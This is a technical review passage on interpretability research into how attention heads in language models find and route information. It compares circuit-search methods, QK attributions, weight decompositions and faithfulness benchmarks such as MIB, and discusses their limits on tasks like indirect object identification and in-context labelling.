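Singular vectors have to be at right angles to one another, and a head has only a limited number of them. A model may represent many more properties than that, in directions that overlap. Sparse autoencoders don't have this restriction, so Kamath and colleagues use their features as the parts in what they call QK attributions. They replace each stream vector with a sum of active features $f_i$, a constant *b* and an error $\varepsilon$:

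$$x_t=\sum_i\alpha_i f_i+b+\varepsilon_t,\qquad x_s=\sum_j\beta_j f_j+b+\varepsilon_s$$

The score then contains a term $\alpha_i\beta_j\,f_i^\top\Omega f_j$ for each pair of features (divided by $\sqrt d$ as before), plus the terms that involve a constant or an error. The sum is exact only because it includes the error terms, which have no interpretation. If the features account for 90% of what the head reads on each side, the feature pairs account for only about 81% of the score.

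To decide which heads deserve this analysis, they use "head loadings". When a feature at one token contributes to a feature at another, the loading is the part that passes through a particular head:

$$\alpha_t\,\alpha_s\,\big(f_t^\top W_OW_V f_s\big)\,A_{t,s}$$

Here $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the sending and receiving features, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_t$ are how active they are. The researchers start from the logit of the model's answer, so the logits guide the selection.

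Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that copy the name attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and, more specifically, because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. They needed to do this in fewer than half as many heads when they held the other heads' attention fixed, presumably because later heads otherwise compensate.

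An earlier set of heads moves "Aunt" forward to "Sally", as previous token heads do. The main feature pair in these heads matches a first name in the query with a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. The pair doesn't encode whether the two tokens are adjacent. The analysis left out positional information, so it doesn't show how such a head would choose the nearest title if the text contained several. In rotary models, features can't fully explain this choice, because the attention score also depends on the distance between the tokens, which isn't in the residual stream.

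In "Aunt Mary Sue", separate pairs of query and key features contribute to the same attention score. "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key, and aunt-and-uncle features match each other, but the cross terms between the two pairs are weak. A head can therefore attend to one token for several independent reasons, and a search that reports only one feature per position would miss some of them.

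### What heads do on ordinary text

Unlike the earlier examples, which start from a task, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) starts from a head and looks at what it does across ordinary text. The tool ranks heads by simple measures, displays the token pairs where each head is most active, and computes QK attributions for any pair. It doesn't need logits, so it can show what a head reads without establishing that the head affects a given answer.

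One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does induction on sounds. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. It copies the same information as in ordinary induction. The attention pattern alone wouldn't show the match on sound, since the line break itself has nothing to do with rhyme.

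Another head has three functions. It links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. Its queries, keys and outputs each form three distinct clusters, which a program could find without naming them. When the text contained a year, the attributions matched a feature for the token "1" with one for the remaining digits, and this match seemed to apply to every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each of those years, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. An attribution explains a single example, and the same explanation may not hold for others.

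The weights can also show which features a head treats alike, much as a swap graph does for prompts. Luger and colleagues passed a "correct answer" feature through the key weights of a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. Several other features that mark relevant content were close to it after passing through the same weights, although they were nearly orthogonal to it in the residual stream. This grouping requires no forward passes or labels, but a person has to decide what the features have in common.

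A third head shows that the tokens a head attends to can be misleading. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", it attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia features at "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The third head appears to detect things that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut its attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, whereas replacing it with 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27. In a controlled test, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country when one of them didn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended most from the country token to the foreign city. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, so detecting mismatches is probably only part of what the head does.

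A label such as "article" or "indefinite determiner" would have been useless for the word "a" in that text, because the relevant information was the feature stored at that position. A search that groups positions by the words they contain could easily have missed that feature.

### Autoencoders on what heads write

Researchers have also trained autoencoders on the heads' outputs. On IOI, the autoencoders for layer 0 and the later layers made the model worse at the task, so they failed to reconstruct something the task requires. A circuit built from their features would also leave it out.

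O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, don't try to interpret the features at all. They use them only to detect which heads behave differently when the model is doing the task. For IOI, the positive examples are ordinary sentences, and the negative ones replace the second mention of the subject with a third name, so that there is no clear answer. An autoencoder with 200 features learns from the head outputs on just ten examples. For each head and example, the method keeps only the number of the most active feature, which serves as a code. If $P_h$ is the set of codes that head *h* produces on positive examples and $N_h$ the set on negative ones, the head's score is

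$$u_h=\frac{|P_h\setminus N_h|}{|P_h\cup N_h|}$$

If a head has codes {6, 11, 14} on positive examples and {6, 9} on negative ones, two of its four distinct codes occur only on positive examples, so it scores 0.5. A softmax is applied to the scores of all the heads, and the heads above a threshold make up the circuit. To find connections, a second version counts pairs of codes that occur together in two heads only on positive examples.

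The method had a higher ROC AUC than ACDC and two older methods at identifying the heads in the manual circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings. It also scored higher on connections for IOI and Greater-Than, but ACDC scored higher on connections for docstrings. The method found the negative name movers, which ACDC often misses, and the whole process usually took under 15 seconds in GPT-2 small.

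These are good results for such a simple method, and they don't depend on the logits. O'Neill and Bui consider not having to choose a metric a fundamental advantage. But they still have to choose negative examples, which specify the task much as a metric would. They tried other kinds and found that sentences with a similar meaning but no clear answer worked best, and writing these requires knowing the task. The codes also show only that a head's output changes, not that the change affects the answer.

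The method can't find token positions, because it averages each head's output over the whole prompt before training the autoencoder. For docstring head 1.4, this would mix the output at the comma with the output at the final "param". The method also keeps only the most active feature, so if an S-inhibition head carries both a position signal and a name signal, the code may record only the stronger one. Training on separate positions would avoid the averaging, but the method would then need to know which positions to compare between positive and negative examples.

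### Breaking up the weights

Autoencoders describe what the residual stream contains but don't show which weights read it. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decompose both together. For each weight matrix, they learn a large set of components, each with a direction $v_c$ that it reads and a direction $u_c$ that it writes. A gate $g_{t,c}$, which is either 0 or 1, switches a component on or off at each token. The components have to reproduce the matrix's output:

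$$\hat y_t=\sum_c e_{t,c}\,u_c,\qquad e_{t,c}=g_{t,c}\,(v_c\cdot x_t)$$

The gates come from a sparse autoencoder that is also trained to reconstruct the residual stream, so each component corresponds to one autoencoder feature. For GPT-2 small, the researchers trained 6,144 components for each of 72 matrices, or 442,368 in all, with an average of 32 active per token in each matrix. The training uses ordinary text and no information about circuits.

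Within a head, the contribution of a query component $c_1$ at *t* and a key component $c_2$ at *s* to the attention score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\big|\,e_{t,c_1}\,e_{s,c_2}\,\langle u_{c_1},u_{c_2}\rangle\big|$$

where the inner product uses only that head's share of each vector. Because of the absolute value, a pair that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it.

Cao and colleagues applied this to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They chose the descriptive names in the table after looking at where each component was active.

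| Head | Attends from | Attends to | Query component | Key component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (duplicate token) | Second "John" | First "John" | "John" | "John" |
| 4.11 (previous token) | "went" | First "John" | "follows a name" | "names" |
| 5.5 (induction) | Second "John" | "went" | "names" | "token followed a name" |
| 8.6 (S-inhibition) | "to" | Second "John" | "preposition" | Names and pronouns, especially repeated ones |
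| 9.6 (name mover) | "to" | "Mary" | Prepositions and verbs linked to a person | "name" |

To test these pairs, they subtracted the components from the weights and recomputed the attention pattern. This removed the induction pattern entirely in head 5.5 and substantially weakened or shifted the attention in the other heads. In head 4.11, the four strongest pairs consisted of components active on nearly every token of the prompt, and these pairs may support the head's general tendency to attend one token back. But removing the pairs about names had the largest effect on its attention from "went" to "John".

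The components also connect across heads. The duplicate-name output of head 3.0 and the induction output of head 5.5 both feed a component in the keys of head 8.6, the S-inhibition head. If this is right, the two earlier heads affect where head 8.6 attends as well as what it copies, so a method that traces only queries and keys, such as ACC++, could still find them.

But the descriptions leave a lot unexplained. "And" follows "Mary" just as "went" follows "John", so matching a name with "token followed a name" can't explain why head 5.5 picks "went" rather than "and". That would take a component for "token after John", and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition didn't learn one. The main value component they found in name mover 9.6 represents female names, raising the output for female names and lowering it for male ones. This is enough to choose "Mary" over "John" but not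 "Matthew" over "Michael". GPT-2 small also handles sentences with two male names, so the decomposition has lost part of what the head reads. The researchers suggest that more components might recover the finer distinctions.

The test itself also has problems. The gate switches a component on at only some tokens, but subtracting the component from the weights removes it at every token, which may disturb other computations. The researchers measured how the edits changed attention on one prompt, which doesn't show how much each pair matters to the answer.

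The search wasn't label-free either, even though the training was. The researchers used Wang and colleagues' circuit to choose which heads to examine and which two tokens to compare, and they ranked the value and output components by their estimated effect on the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". The formula doesn't require this guidance for queries and keys. A 15-token prompt has 17,280 combinations of a head and two positions, so with 32 active components on each side, there are about 18 million pairs to score. Scoring them takes one forward pass and some multiplication, so a program could score them all and then patch the highest-ranking pairs to see which affect the logits.

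## How well the searches resolve circuits

The resolution of a search is how much detail it gets right about a circuit, and it has four levels. For head 8.6 in the IOI circuit, a search can find the right head, the right positions (the head writes at END and reads from S2), the right input (mainly its value at S2) and the right information (where the first "John" was, more than the name itself). A search can succeed at one level and fail at another. ACDC found docstring head 1.4, for example, but its output couldn't show that the head does different jobs at two positions.

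Researchers test a search by comparing its result with a circuit that people found by hand, running it on a model with a known circuit built in, or ablating everything outside the circuit it finds and measuring faithfulness. The table shows what each test can check.

| Level | Agreement with a hand-found circuit | Recovery of a built-in circuit | Faithfulness under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Yes | Yes | Only for the whole set of heads |
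| Position | Only where people looked | Only if the known circuit lists positions | Only if the ablation treats positions separately |
| Query, key or value | Only where people traced it | Only if the known circuit separates them | Only if the ablation cuts individual connections |
| Information | Only by comparing interpretations | Yes, from the variables of the known program | Only what the counterfactual happens to isolate |

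Most published scores treat each head as a single node, so they reveal nothing about positions.

### Agreement with a hand-found circuit

Conmy and colleagues scored each search by how well it agreed with earlier manual work. They marked every edge as inside or outside the manual circuit, ran each search at many thresholds and computed the ROC AUC.

This test can give a better search a lower score if the manual circuit is missing heads. Suppose four heads that Wang and colleagues left out do matter for IOI. A search that ranks their 26 heads above the other 118 scores 100%, even if it puts the four missing heads last. A search that ranks those four first, followed by the 26, scores 96.6%, because the test counts each of the four as a mistake.

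The IOI circuit has gaps. For example, it leaves out MLPs. Wang and colleagues also looked closely at only five tokens, so if a search were scored on positions against their circuit, a head that matters at "gave" would count as an error.

The score also depends on settings that are hard to choose for a new behaviour, because there is no manual circuit to check the results against. Conmy and colleagues found that the searches were very sensitive to the counterfactual prompts, and that several tasks seemed to need a particular metric. ACDC did well on docstrings with that task's own metric, but worse on IOI with the logit difference.

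Agreement with the circuits people have found is still a useful minimum check, since a search that missed the name movers would clearly be broken. CD-T passes this check, as do O'Neill and Bui's discrete codes. But passing can't show that a search has found more than people did.

### Circuits built into a model

Building a model whose circuit is known avoids this problem. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and the Tracr compiler turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models, one of which reverses a list. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from counterfactual prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when it replaced them with zeros.

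Compiled weights look quite different from trained ones, so success on them may not carry over to trained models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes InterpBench, a benchmark that addresses this by training a new transformer to keep the program's computation and circuit while its weights come to resemble those of an ordinary model. When the researchers applied this procedure to 30 more programs, only 8 of the resulting models passed their check.

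Most errors in searches on these models are missed edges. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three methods on 16 InterpBench models, and missed edges made up 72–81% of the errors. Its own method, CircuitLasso, added 0.44 false edges per model and missed 1.90 true ones. EAP-IG added 0.54 and missed 1.65, for slightly fewer errors in total. The paper treats false edges as the more serious problem, which favours its own method. But for anyone who wants a list of the positions a head reads, a missed edge leaves a position off the list, with no sign of the omission in the output.

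These models are small and run simple programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* points out that for real transformers, there is no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for comparison.

### What faithfulness scores measure

Faithfulness doesn't require a known circuit, so researchers can measure it in any model. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, MIB, covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. To avoid having to pick one circuit size, it measures faithfulness *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and combines the results into two scores:

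$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between the circuit and the model, so 0 is best.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known IOI circuit built in, so two of the tests can be compared. Higher scores are better for this circuit.

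| Method | Built-in circuit, ROC AUC | CMD on IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD on IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

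The methods rank differently on the built-in circuit than on the real models. Information flow routes recover the built-in circuit as well as the first version of EAP-IG does, but their circuits in the real models are far less faithful. Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but does worse than random on the built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are missing. The built-in column comes from a single model, where random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little.

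CMD barely reflects the quality of small circuits, which are the ones people could hope to understand. It integrates over the share of edges, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges contribute about 1% of the total. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1% and matched the model exactly from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.014, as good as the best scores in the table. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is about 325, nearly five times as many as in ACDC's whole Greater-Than circuit.

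A different problem with CPR is that it rewards circuits for exceeding the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, which means that its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the model did, on average. A circuit can do this by including heads that promote the right name and leaving out heads that suppress it, such as the negative name movers. EAP-IG's CMD on the same task is 0.04. The two scores can't describe the same circuits, because CMD measures the average distance from 1 and would be at least 2.2 for circuits with a CPR of 3.20. Presumably the CPR circuits contain the most helpful edges, and the CMD circuits contain the edges with the largest absolute scores.

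CPR scores from different papers may not be comparable either. For EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small, Arad and colleagues give 1.85, while *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) gives 0.97.

The shared task was a competition on MIB. Three teams entered its circuit track, which used a private test set with new names for IOI. The CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small was already low at 0.03, and the best entries cut it to 0.02. One team resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, among other changes to how it selected edges. This generally worked well, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B the team's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

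In newer results, the better method depends on the score. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outscored the full model. JuntaLearner had the lower (better) CMD, averaging about 0.24 compared with about 0.92 for MAttr.

### How the ablation moves the score

Scores also depend on what replaces the ablated parts. In MIB, EAP's circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small had a CMD of 0.03 when the search used counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues note that the evaluation also uses counterfactual activations, so it favours searches that do the same. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals reveal more of the true circuit.

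The score also depends on which edges the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 0.1 has 409 outgoing edges, so if a circuit includes only one of them, the test keeps the other 408 as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this practice raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges that the search selected. A high score from such a test may show that the search found the right heads, but not that it found the right edges between them.

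### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even with an ideal faithfulness test, it would be hard to single out one circuit if many could pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for such circuits by varying how common the prompt tokens were. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" leads to "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands or a mixed control set, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

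The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the edges that appeared for only one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band also differed, even though they did the same thing. The differences between bands therefore don't show that the models copy rare and common tokens differently.

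To check whether the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests found a difference in those six. However, the study's circuits combine all token positions, so it would have missed a difference in position, and heads might still handle rare and common tokens at different positions.

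Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, went further and searched for circuits that overlap as little as possible. They looked for "sheaves", subgraphs that can do the task even when everything else outputs zero. Their method learns an on/off switch for each edge, where $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the chance that edge *e* stays on. After finding one sheaf *R*, it searches again with a penalty for reusing *R*'s edges:

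$$\mathcal L_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

where *E* is the set of all edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. As the researchers collected more sheaves, up to twenty, the edges common to all of them kept dwindling. They even found a sheaf with only three edges, and none of the three was indispensable, since they could remove any one of them from the model and still find other good sheaves.

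Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single mechanism and that a search finds one of many valid versions. They argue that researchers who use built-in circuits or prefer small circuits wrongly assume there is one right answer.

The result shows that accuracy alone can't identify a circuit, but it is weaker evidence about what the model normally does. Removing the first sheaf's edges leaves the rest of the model intact, including 93% of the second sheaf, but accuracy falls to 46%, which is no better than guessing. So either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the other edges in the model interfere with the second sheaf. In both cases, the second sheaf is not a complete spare copy that works alongside the first.

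High accuracy is also easy to reach on this task, because "Mary" only has to score above "John". A head that attended evenly to all the words and lowered the logit of every name in the prompt would lower "John" twice as much as "Mary", giving perfect accuracy without anything like the S-inhibition heads. I don't know whether the three-edge sheaf works this way, but three edges only allow a single path through two components, so its method must be much simpler than the one Wang and colleagues traced.

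### How stable the scores are

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so the search averages it over a sample of prompts and keeps the edge if the average is above a cut-off. Suppose an edge's effect averages 0.10 over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.50. The standard error is then 0.05, so with a cut-off of 0.08 the search would drop the edge in about a third of repeated samples. A circuit with many such edges will differ from sample to sample.

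To measure this, they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and ran the whole search on each. They also rephrased the prompts, changed the replacement activations and varied the settings. The tests covered EAP and three related estimators on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. The results were substantially unstable at every stage. Even exact patching scores varied widely from one IOI prompt to the next, the gradient estimates added further noise, and the final circuits varied greatly.

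Some of this variation between prompts may be real rather than noise, because GPT-2 small seems to solve IOI somewhat differently depending on which name comes first. Haklay and colleagues added up absolute scores, which may be part of why their edge rankings changed much less between sets of prompts.

There is less evidence about searches that separate positions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared PEAP with a variant based on a different attribution method, using ten tasks and two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. On average, the two methods' lists of top 200 edges shared 42% of all the edges in either list, or about 118 edges. Chance would rarely give more than 6%. The methods therefore find much of the same structure, but about 80 of the edges in each list are missing from the other.

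### A circuit spread over many heads

So far, the tests have mostly involved circuits with a few dozen important heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a much harder case. Each prompt lists up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a made-up label, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label one more sentence. Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 1 nat means the right label is 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one, and 0.2 nats means it is 1.2 times as probable.

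In this account, each label token acts as a memory slot. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of the preceding sentence into it. At the final arrow, about ninety "reader" heads attend to slots whose class matches the new sentence and copy the labels stored there. About two dozen "brake" heads suppress the most recent label.

This work reaches all four levels of resolution. When Gao and Gao exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt, Qwen's margin changed by −7.18 nats. Patching only the values that the eight sharpest readers take from the label tokens changed the margin by −2.16, while patching these heads' keys changed it by +0.56, the wrong direction. When Gao and Gao changed the class of one sentence, patching the same heads' keys gave −0.55 and patching their values gave +0.10. So the readers use keys to find a slot by its class and values to copy its label. Replacing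 a sentence with another of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08, which suggests that little else about the sentence matters.

Gao and Gao chose the positions themselves (the label tokens and the final arrow) and wrote pairs of prompts that match token for token. Their results therefore test how well screening works once the positions are known, but not whether a label-free search could have found them.

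Even with that help, screening heads one at a time finds very little. In Qwen, removing the most important single reader lowers the score by 0.09 nats, while removing twenty readers together lowers it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads raises it by 0.02. In Llama, no single head in layers 16 to 27 moved the margin by more than 0.12, but removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised it by 1.90 on new prompts, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

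Gao and Gao attribute this to a limit on how much each head can write. In Qwen, no head contributes more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. In practice, 14 heads supply half of the change when the new sentence switches class, and 46 supply 80%.

The limit on output strength doesn't fully explain why there are so many readers. Removing seventeen readers increased the loss on rare-word labels by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three only reduced that increase to 0.46 nats. Stronger output from these three doesn't fully replace the other heads, so the others must carry something that the three lack.

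### Screening the remaining heads

The first version of the Qwen circuit had 67 heads and didn't reproduce the whole margin, so Gao and Gao searched for the missing heads. They removed heads one at a time at the final arrow, on 144 prompts, and looked for losses of more than 0.03 nats with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The size threshold matters because, among 640 heads with no effect, about 32 would have a 95% interval that excluded zero by chance.

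| Model and layers | Heads screened | Heads added | Circuit size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layers 20–27 | 256 | 8 | 75 |
| Qwen3-4B, layers 0–19 | 640 | 4 | 79 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 352 | 12 | 107 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 288 | 17 | 111 |

In SmolLM3, the twelve additions were four readers, seven heads that read the new sentence, and one that attends mainly to the start of the prompt. In Llama, seven of the additions were readers and eight read the new sentence. Removing the additions that weren't readers lowered performance on rare-word labels by 0.68 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.50 in Llama, while removing random sets of heads had almost no effect. So the screens in these two models found heads that matter, and most of them had roles already in the account.

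In the early layers of Qwen, by contrast, only one of the 640 heads passed the threshold, and 636 had effects within 0.02 of zero. Gao and Gao added the four largest anyway. They predicted that any early heads important for rare labels would read the label tokens. Instead, one of the four put 97% of its attention on the arrows after the example sentences, two attended mainly to the new sentence, and the fourth was mixed. Adding all four barely reduced the damage from removing the rest.

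Gao and Gao describe what remains as the sum of about six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each. If those effects were all in the same direction, they would add up to well over 1 nat. But removing all the unnamed early heads together had an effect of only 0.29 nats on rare-word labels, an average of about 0.0005 per head, so most of the individual effects must cancel or be smaller than Gao and Gao describe. An effect of 0.0005 is a sixtieth of the threshold. Detecting it as reliably as an effect at the threshold would take 3,600 times as many prompts, or about half a million, if results varied as much from prompt to prompt.

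The list of heads also depends on the labels. When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", many more heads in Qwen helped copy them. Gao and Gao predicted that at most ten new heads would pass the threshold in the last eight layers, but found 37. Those and 73 others from earlier layers brought the circuit to 189 heads. The problem may also get worse in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the largest single reader's share of the margin fell from 22% at 0.6 billion parameters to 15% at 8 billion.

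### Whether the larger circuit is more faithful

The choice of replacement activations can decide the result of testing these circuits. Gao and Gao first replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary text. The margin collapsed equally whether they kept their circuit, random heads or no heads at all, so the test couldn't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. Using averages over similar prompts with the same two labels did separate good circuits from bad ones.

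One control mistakenly took its replacement from the next prompt in the dataset, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of made-up labels. The replacement therefore carried the same solution. The 79-head circuit seemed to beat the full model by 0.49 nats on symbol labels such as "foo" and "bar", but after the correction it fell short by 0.28 nats.

We can apply MIB's faithfulness formula to Gao and Gao's numbers from the corrected test. Removing all the heads lowers the score on symbol labels by 0.69 nats, so the 79-head circuit, which falls 0.28 nats short of the model, has a faithfulness of (0.69 − 0.28)/0.69, or 0.59. The 189-head circuit exceeds the model by 0.89 nats, which gives 2.3. Gao and Gao take this as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. The result does show that the 189 heads are enough to produce the answer, but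 the circuit leaves out many heads that suppress it. The larger circuit therefore matches the model's behaviour less closely than the smaller one. The test also changes heads only at the final arrow, so it doesn't show whether the circuit can build the memory slots.

### Shared directions instead of single heads

If no single head is responsible, a search could look for what the heads have in common. Gao and Gao argue that we can describe a population of heads by the direction it reads or writes in the residual stream. For each task, the heads that store a sentence's class all write along one direction. The researchers added this direction to the label tokens and the final arrow in prompts with classes that the model can't normally learn, such as whether a word has an even number of letters. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, and random directions had no such effect.

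The readers' queries give similar evidence. In Qwen, two heads write the class of the new sentence at the final arrow. About 64% of what they write lies in the directions that the readers use to match classes, compared with 4% for the same number of random directions. A list of ninety readers would not show this, and a description by direction also works for models that use different heads.

The evidence is weaker for a third direction, which signals that a label has appeared more than once and makes the readers attend to the slots. Adding it to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 0.58 nats. When the researchers removed it from the queries of twenty readers, the margin still rose by 0.43 nats, so most of its effect on the answer does not depend on those queries.

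Directions therefore recover some of the information that a search for individual heads loses, but they have limits. The three readers couldn't replace the other seventeen, so heads in the same population aren't interchangeable. Gao and Gao also found their directions by comparing prompts that differed in a property they had already chosen, such as the class of a sentence or whether a label was repeated. They have not identified any shared direction for the hundreds of early heads in Qwen with tiny effects.
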